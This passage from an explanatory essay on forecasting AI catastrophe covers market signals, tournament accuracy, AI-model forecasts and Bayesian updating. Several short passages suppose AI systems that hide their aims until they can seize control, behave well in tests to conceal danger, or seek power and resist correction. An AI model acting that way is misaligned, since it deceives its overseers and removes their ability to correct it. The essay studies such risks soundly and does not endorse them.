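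The simplest model in the study, taken literally, implies that each release lowered investors' expectations of growth, the yearly probability they assigned to doom or bliss, or both. If the whole effect came from doom or bliss, that probability would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points over the 30 releases, so it would have had to start at 2.9% a year or more, which is at least about 26% per decade. Andrews and Farboodi accept that such figures may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

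They also tested whether a change in the probability of doom or bliss could be the whole explanation. Ordinary bonds and inflation-protected bonds that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio moved, at least for longer-term bonds, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else.

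One possibility is that AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who buy bonds worry about their wages and save more. Kung and Paron propose another in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When growth speeds up, the American government collects much more tax and spends only slightly more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth could lower yields by about 0.7 points. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which might be expected to fall if this explanation were right.

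The type of release may matter too. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models that anyone could download. It is hard to see why extinction risk would fall in one case and rise in the other by enough to explain these changes.

Over a longer period, real rates have risen. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. An extinction risk of 10% per decade would add roughly that much. But in the days around AI model releases, their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.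 News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise and news about monetary policy explained none of it, so they call the rise a puzzle.

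## What can be checked instead, and what have the checks shown?

Since nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction, one check is to grade the same person's other forecasts. If people who expect catastrophe had predicted the past few years better than those who don't, their warnings would deserve more weight. To test this, the organisers of the 2022 tournament included many questions that would have answers within a few years.

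### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
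| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected, so anyone who learned of one result should have become much less surprised by the others. Together they may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, giving odds of somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 that the experts understood AI progress better. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

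Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and progress happened to be rapid in AI but not in these climate technologies.

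Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Their success is a poor guide to forecasting catastrophe, since a rule that always predicts no change would score perfectly on catastrophe questions until the year a catastrophe occurred.

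The institute then sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so neither the more worried forecasters nor the less worried ones can cite their short-range record as support. Short-range skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions, few of them about AI, measure a person's skill only roughly, and the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship.

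Even a perfect measure of short-range skill would help only if skill at predicting the next three years carries over to the next 75. The short-range questions may also be of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters answered many of them similarly while disagreeing strongly about the risks they were meant to help predict. If worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, we can't use those results to tell which group is right about 2100.

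The groups do differ on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either result would mainly be evidence about when AGI arrives, though, and in the tournament's follow-up survey, assuming that AGI had arrived removed only a small part of the disagreement about extinction.

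### Forecasts of AI progress since 2021

Other comparisons show the same underestimation. Jacob Steinhardt, who compiled the records of past catastrophes, also ran forecasting contests on AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what experts and superforecasters had predicted. Hypermind's superforecasters were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

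In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of more recent progress. Some of his examples are below.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
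| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 |

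Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were the slowest to anticipate progress, followed by AI experts, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts were mostly too low, even though he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He says this was partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

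Todd chose the examples, and most reflect the same acceleration, so they don't amount to many independent checks. Still, they make it hard to argue that people who expect rapid progress have simply believed the companies' advertising. But most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now, and they were right. A catastrophe is an effect on the world, so a person could predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about the danger.

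The correction might have only a limited effect on an estimate built from Carlsmith's six premises. In 2023 the superforecasters already gave an 80% chance that powerful planning systems would become feasible by 2070. If they raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise from about 1% to about 1.25%. Most of their optimism came from later premises, about whether people would prevent serious damage and keep control. Faster progress might change those answers too, by leaving less time to prepare, but we can't tell from test scores by how much.

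Someone who forecasts a technology well may not be as good at forecasting how people respond to it. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to begin reasoning in written notes and then to act as agents, and he was close on the scale of computing power. His political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. Kokotajlo also assigned a 65% probability to Carlsmith's argument as a whole. His record is a good reason to trust his view of what AI will be able to do, but the 65% also depends on how governments and companies behave.

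### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Ordinary scoring is possible only after the outcome is known. Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts, so the organiser can pay the rewards immediately. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide people with strong forecasting records into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster can't see the other group's answers, but if she expects its members to work hard and judge well, her best guess at their answer is her best guess at the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and the 2022 tournament used rewards of this kind.

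The method can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed her answer alone would lose the prize, so forecasters who agree on a lazy answer have no incentive to switch to a careful one.

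Karger and colleagues prove that forecasters will settle on the careful answer if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the careful work. They also assume that forecasters expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. That assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophe, since the worried and sceptical groups in Karger's later project hardly converged.

The main evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the forecasts closest to what happened, a second group that the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be chosen at random. On the main measure, the first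 two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which also took into account how uncertain people said they were, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching what happened.

This is encouraging, but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the experiment had participants predict a panel of superforecasters instead of having two similar groups predict each other. The participants may have trusted the panel to be close to the truth, and the panel was competing for a prize based on real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people forecast well when they try to match skilled forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy. For a catastrophe by 2100, the outcome will be known too late to reward either group.

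Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can verify the answers, and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend their use yet. In one experiment on a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth, and people on fixed pay were more honest. The game was very simple and lasted many rounds, which made coordination easy. A more favourable study found that scoring people against a combined group estimate improved their forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring them with the Brier score did.

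Even honest, hard-working forecasters have a reason to hold back what they know. Suppose a forecaster finds a new argument that raises her own estimate from 1% to 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the other group has also found it and will say 10%, and an 80% chance that they have missed it and will say 1%. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from their answer, her best report is the average she expects:

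0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

Someone who believes 10% would report 2.8% to the organiser. Karger and colleagues propose large teams, because someone on the other side will then probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But these chances are not independent when everyone has the same training and reads the same things.

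Shared sources can also make two groups agree when both are wrong. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, and the teams gave similar answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander compared the answers with a leading scientific paper and found the rankings broadly reasonable. He added that he wouldn't be very impressed even by a perfect match, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and copied it. If both teams had copied an error from the paper, they would still have scored well under reciprocal scoring.

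In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other participants' views tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but those who were better at predicting real events did not. The first result is therefore a weak argument for low estimates.

### Forecasts by AI models

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standard test of forecasting. In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The dashboard uses four leading models, chosen by their scores on an index of general capability. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model searches the web and gives probabilities with a short explanation every week, according to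 the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. On 10 September 2026, the median probability of a ten-percent catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. A few months earlier, the institute's expert panel had given 0.3% by the end of 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

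A fivefold range is small compared with the differences among people, but this agreement is weak evidence because the models come from two companies and have probably learned from much of the same text. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found similar agreement among 241 models. The middle 90% of them put the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of AI researchers had given answers between 0% and 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their answers probably repeat human estimates to some extent.

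The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so this could mean that better reasoning leads to more concern. But price is only a rough measure of ability, and the rise could also reflect differences in training.

The main question is whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to questions about catastrophe. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses two kinds of question on which AI forecasters have done worse. The first is the conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one thing is if another happens. When the institute tested this about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters.

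Each model on the dashboard also forecast the top score on the capability index in March 2027. When the model then assumed a score that it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%. This factor comes from the kind of forecast that has been hard for AI models.

Even an accurate conditional forecast would not show that faster progress causes the extra risk. Capabilities might outrun expectations because governments have imposed few restrictions, and the lack of restrictions could itself be dangerous. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times to see what difference that makes. Morris suggests using simulated worlds in a similar way to test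 whether people can judge very small probabilities. Such tests would give forecasters repeated outcomes, which real catastrophes can't provide, although the real world is harder to predict than a game.

AI progress itself is the other weak area. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think this record shows a problem. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to dismiss, even if they all come from one unexpectedly steep trend. The models give higher probabilities of catastrophe for faster progress, so underestimating progress would make their risk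 estimates too low by their own reasoning.

The dashboard is more useful for asking the same question cheaply and often. But its median can change without any news about risk, because newer models will replace the original four. If a model that gave 7.5% for 2050 replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to at least 6.75% even if the other three forecasts didn't change.

### Smaller harms

Smaller AI disasters are the only check that involves real harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median probability of 62% that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel also estimated that, if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so forecasters may not have to wait long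 for this check.

The sizes of many events could help estimate the probability of catastrophe, though a single event would help little. In many kinds of disaster, frequency falls fairly regularly as size increases. Suppose AI causes 20 disasters in a decade that each kill at least 50 people. The table shows what would follow if disasters became ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, and if they became only about three times rarer.

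| Deaths | Ten times rarer | About three times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 20 disasters a decade | 20 disasters a decade |
| At least 500 | 2 disasters a decade | 6 disasters a decade |
| At least 800 million | 1-in-800,000 chance per decade | 1-in-200 chance per decade |

Counting disasters that kill at least 500 people would help show which pattern is right. Counting six instead of two would change the estimated chance of a ten-percent catastrophe by a factor of 4,000. A small error in the pattern would therefore ruin the estimate, and a decade might not provide enough disasters to measure the pattern well.

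The calculation also assumes that small and large disasters have the same kinds of causes. The panel most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A software error that cuts off a hospital's power is some evidence of the risk of a much larger power failure, but little evidence of whether an AI system would try to take control from people. A system that concealed its aims until it was likely to succeed might cause no small disasters at all, so a decade without any would give little reassurance about that danger.

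Small disasters could also make large ones less likely. Some panellists expected small accidents to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The same accident could therefore be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought and also lead them to control it.

The smaller event is also a poor test of who is right about catastrophe. Superforecasters on the panel gave it a 70% chance, higher than the experts' 62%, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were much less worried about AI catastrophe than the experts. If the event happens by 2050, the likelihood ratio will favour the superforecasters by 1.13 to 1, so on these forecasts a deadly AI accident would not show that the more worried group was right. If it doesn't happen, the ratio will favour the experts by 1.27 to 1.

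A more informative count would record how incidents happen as well as how much damage they do. The Automated AI Risk Outlook already includes forecasts of harm from misalignment incidents, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend. Repeated cases of deployed systems seeking power or resisting correction would be direct evidence about Carlsmith's premise that alignment is difficult, even if nobody died.

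## How would a consistent estimate move over time?

If deployed AI systems repeatedly resisted correction, most people would raise their estimate of the risk. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase, as long as they can say how probable such incidents would be both if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and is waiting for a test result. The result has a 60% chance of being alarming if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if one isn't. She can imagine 1,000 worlds that fit everything she knows. A catastrophe is coming in 100 of them, and the result is alarming in 60 of those. No catastrophe is coming in the other 900, and the result is alarming in 180 of those.

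If she sees the alarming result, she is in one of 240 worlds. Of those, 60 end in catastrophe, so her estimate should rise to 60/240, or 25%. If she doesn't see it, she is in one of the other 760 worlds. Of those, 40 end in catastrophe, so her estimate should fall to 40/760, or about 5.3%.

The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability:

p(catastrophe | result) = p(catastrophe) × p(result | catastrophe) / p(result).

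The formula for no catastrophe has the same denominator. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels p(result) and leaves Bayes' rule in odds form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The researcher starts with odds of 1 to 9. An alarming result is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming, so seeing one raises her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The absence of an alarming result is half as probable if a catastrophe is coming (40% versus 80%), so it lowers her odds to 1 to 18, or 5.3%.

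People who agree on what a result means can still change their estimates by very different amounts. An alarming result that would move one person from 50% to 75% would move another from 1% to only 2.9%.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the test, the researcher should expect an alarming result with a probability of 24%, because it occurs in 240 of the 1,000 worlds. The average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is

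0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.26% = 6% + 4% = 10%.

This average equals her current estimate, as it would for any test, because a test only sorts the 100 worlds that end in catastrophe into two groups, here the 60 with an alarming result and the 40 without one. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later, a rule Eliezer Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

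The rule forbids counting every possible result as support for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who described witch trials in 1631. Courts took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches were supposed to pretend to be innocent. Similarly, someone who takes an AI system's bad behaviour in a test as a sign of danger can't also take good behaviour as a sign of danger, on the ground that the system must be hiding its aims. Good behaviour has to lower his estimate, though perhaps only slightly if he thinks a dangerous system would probably hide its aims.

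The rule allows a person to predict the direction of the change. The researcher has a 76% chance of lowering her estimate, but the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large, so the average change is zero. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, criticises Yudkowsky for treating a steady drift in one direction as a sign of poor reasoning. In Lewis's example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Since she thinks he will probably win, she should expect the next piece of news to favour him. Good news might move her estimate to 63% and bad news to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, her estimate will probably rise, but the average of the possible estimates is still 60%.

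A consistent person can't expect her estimate to be higher, on average, next year than it is now. If she does expect that, she should raise her estimate now.

### Carlsmith on predictable worry

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith applies this rule to a pattern he had seen in himself and others. A company releases a better AI model, and people who weren't worried become worried. This is reasonable if the progress surprised them, but if they had expected it, their earlier estimate should already have allowed for it.

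His example uses GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. His estimate now should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But GPT-6 still feels remote to him, so he may just say 10%. Or he may consider both cases but guess only 20% for the frightening one, which gives him 18% overall. When GPT-6 arrives and is as clever as he expected, he fully feels the danger for the first time and jumps to 50%.

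This inconsistency could cost him money, assuming a bet on doom could pay out. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, and he agrees in advance to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. He thinks this is a good deal because he expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case. But when GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, he values the ticket at $50 and still has to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his own 2021 report. He estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that advanced planning systems would be feasible, which together imply a risk of about 8% if the systems are feasible. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk implies if he were facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion.

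He attributes the mistake to a difference between explicit beliefs and gut feelings. A person's explicit beliefs can allow for an event long before it happens, while their gut feelings respond mainly to what they can see. A young soldier may accept before he leaves home that the trenches will be terrible and that some of his friends will die, and still be changed by the experience. A patient who has always known she will die learns something from a scan showing that she has months to live.

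An expected event can raise someone's p(doom) just by becoming vivid, because gut feelings influence the numbers people give. In 2022 a friend told Carlsmith that AI agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he agreed. Months later, researchers put 25 AI agents into an environment like the computer game The Sims, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith then felt more inclined to believe that we, too, live in a simulation, although he had learned almost nothing unexpected from their paper.

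One remedy is to imagine that the future model already exists, estimate the risk in that situation, and weight the answer by the probability of reaching it. This works only if the future reaction deserves trust. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash far more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate now. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the future reaction is a judgement call. He generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and he would trust that self equally if the real machines turned out less frightening than he had imagined.

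### How far an estimate can be expected to rise

Conservation of expected evidence also limits the chance of a large increase. Suppose someone whose estimate is 10% thought she had a 60% chance of later being at 20% or more. Her future estimates would then average at least 12%, so her current estimate shouldn't be 10%. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow to x times its current size is at most 1/x. Someone at 1% should think she has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

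The limit is severe for very low estimates. David Thorstad gave an estimate of 0.00002% in his review of Carlsmith's report. If that estimate is consistent, it has at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99% or below.

Carlsmith applies the limit to people who say they will take the risk seriously once it has the usual academic credentials. Suppose someone puts the probability of doom below 0.1%, but would raise it above 1% if a leading journal published the argument for it. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper appearing in the next decade, that possibility alone should put his estimate above 0.1%, so his current estimate is too low.

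People who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time. They think that no catastrophe is probably coming, and evidence tends to point towards the truth. A sceptic whose estimate keeps rising therefore has some reason to suspect that it started too low.

There are exceptions, and Carlsmith illustrates one with an example from Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10%, even though she will probably survive.

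Someone who thinks AGI will likely arrive this century and probably be safe is in a similar position. Her estimate should rise as AGI approaches, then fall if it proves harmless. But if she is 80% sure that AGI will arrive and all the danger comes through it, learning that it will definitely arrive multiplies her estimate by only 1.25, for example from 8% to 10%. If her estimate rises from 8% to 50%, she must also have changed her mind about something else.

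The example also assumes she can't tell a large waterfall from a small one until she is close. Some people who expect doom think AI is like this, and everything will look fine until shortly before disaster. Carlsmith accepts that some dangers may give little warning, but objects when people use this idea selectively. In 2018 he overheard someone say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. If making certain observations would raise an estimate, not making them has to lower it.

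### How much an estimate should move in total

A person's estimate may rise and fall many times before the question is settled. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that, for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement in a probability over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%.

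For example, the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Chance | Estimate of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails first | 50% | 25%, then 0% | 0.0625 |
| Heads, then tails | 25% | 25%, then 50%, then 0% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, then heads | 25% | 25%, then 50%, then 100% | 0.3125 |

The average movement, weighted by the chances, is also 0.1875. The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate changes from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

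(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p).

Conservation of expected evidence means that q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a series of changes.

Someone who starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Her expected movement over the whole period is also 0.09 if she eventually learns for certain whether the catastrophe happens, and less if some uncertainty remains at the end. A single swing from 10% to 40% has a movement of 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the full expected amount. Swinging back to 10% doubles her total movement to 0.18.

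Large swings can come from overreaction. Suppose the researcher waiting for her test result squares the likelihood ratio of each result, so that 3 becomes 9 and one half becomes one quarter. An alarming result now takes her from 10% to 50% instead of 25%, and a reassuring one takes her to 2.7% instead of 5.3%. Her expected movement is about four times her expected reduction in uncertainty. Her future estimates also average 14%, above her current 10%. For someone below 50%, 1 − 2p is positive, so an estimate that rises on average also moves more than its expected reduction in uncertainty. The predictable worry that Carlsmith describes would therefore show up in this measure.

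But the result concerns averages, so one person's record can't prove that she overreacted. Half of the people who watch the two coins see heads first, and they have more movement than average without making any mistake. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that someone who starts at 10% and updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64. Passing that limit would take 19 moves between 10% and 40%. They think the true limits are lower than the ones they can prove. Even so, the most erratic of a hundred forecasters could easily be someone who had simply received confusing evidence.

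Very little movement is even harder to interpret. Going from 10% to 40% in 30 steps of one percentage point produces a total movement of only 0.003. The forecaster could have updated too slowly, or the evidence could have arrived in small pieces that all supported a higher estimate. Total movement is also weak evidence about whether the starting estimate was sensible.

A person's stated probability may also vary more than their underlying belief. Paul Christiano said he might answer 50%, 66% or 33% on different days. Going from 50% to 66% to 33% is a movement of about 0.13, over half of what someone at 50% should expect before the question is settled. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, averaging several days' answers would give a better estimate than any one of them.

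### Movement in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin tested their result on 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 forecasters, who followed 291 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the forecasters moved their forecasts too much. Those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, so this seems to be a lasting habit. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to produce this much extra movement, typically about 13 percentage points for someone whose real belief was 50%. The organisers paid people for taking part, not for accuracy, so the forecasters may have been less careful than people with money at stake.

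Betting prices followed the rule more closely. On the betting exchange Betfair, the odds during nearly 300,000 sporting contests moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Estimates from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little. Markets may smooth out individual overreactions, but sport and geopolitics differ too much for this comparison to show whether they do.

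Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI risk, a person could change her estimate too much after a minor news story and too little after a decisive discovery.

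### Quiet years and moving deadlines

An estimate can also change because time has passed. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance of happening by 2036, and thinks the risk is the same every year. The chance of avoiding one for all ten years is then 90%. After two years without a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one for the remaining eight is 0.9 to the power of 8/10, or about 91.9%, so her estimate for 2036 should fall to about 8.1%. If she instead gives a probability for "within the next ten years", the period now ends in 2038 and her estimate is still 10%.

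The fall to 8.1% is consistent with conservation of expected evidence. In 2026 there was a 2.1% chance of the catastrophe happening in the first two years, which would have raised the estimate to 100%. The probability-weighted average is 0.979 × 8.1% + 0.021 × 100%, or 10%. Lewis notes that experienced forecasters regularly lower their estimates in this way on questions with a deadline. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would be left to hold the 100% estimate, so people would only see the estimate fall.

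If she is unsure of the yearly risk, her ten-year estimate should fall slightly as years pass without a catastrophe, because those years are evidence that the risk is lower. For example, if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% per decade or zero, her estimate goes from 10% to 9.8% after two such years.

The risk may not be constant, either. The forum post *updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* gives formulas for risks that rise or fall over time. The table applies one of them to an estimate of 10% by 2036. The yearly risk falls in proportion to the square root of the time since 2026 in the first row and rises in proportion to the square of that time in the last.

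| Yearly risk | By 2036, estimated in 2026 | By 2036, estimated in 2028 | Within ten years, estimated in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 10% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Rising | 10% | 9.9% | 16.6% |

The last row most closely matches the view of someone who expects most of the danger to come from later, more powerful systems. Her ten-year estimate can rise by two-thirds in two years without any news, because the ten-year window then includes more of the dangerous period.

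Time without a catastrophe can lower the overall probability of one while raising the probability for the immediate future. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses this effect for cases such as waiting for a bus. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a bus will come in the next nine minutes, with a 10% chance for each minute, and 10% sure that it won't come at all. After eight minutes without a bus, it is equally likely to come in the ninth minute or never. The overall chance of a bus has fallen from 90% to 50%, while the chance of one in the next minute has risen from 10% to 50%. Similarly, someone who gave the same probabilities for an AI catastrophe over nine years could, after eight years without one, think it less likely overall but more likely in the coming year.

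### When people change the risk

An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can change because the forecaster learns more about the risk or because the risk itself changes. In the same way, a car owner's estimate of the risk of a crash can change because a mechanic inspects the brakes or because he repairs them. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 4% if governments agree on an effective treaty and 16% if they don't, and thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Her estimate is 10%. If governments then sign the treaty, it should fall to 4%. The fall does not mean that 10% was too high, because she had already allowed for both possibilities.

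A policy she had fully expected would not change her estimate when it passed. If she had been certain of the treaty, her estimate would have been 4% from the start.

New policies can also be evidence. If a government imposed emergency restrictions on AI companies, the restrictions might make everyone safer, but they might also be a sign that officials had learned something alarming. A person could reasonably support the restrictions and still raise her estimate when she heard about them.

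### Arguments nobody had considered

All of this assumes that a person has already considered every relevant possibility. According to *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard rule for learning is to set the probability of any possibility that conflicts with new evidence to zero, then scale up the others in proportion until they total 100%. This rule can't give any probability to a possibility the person never considered.

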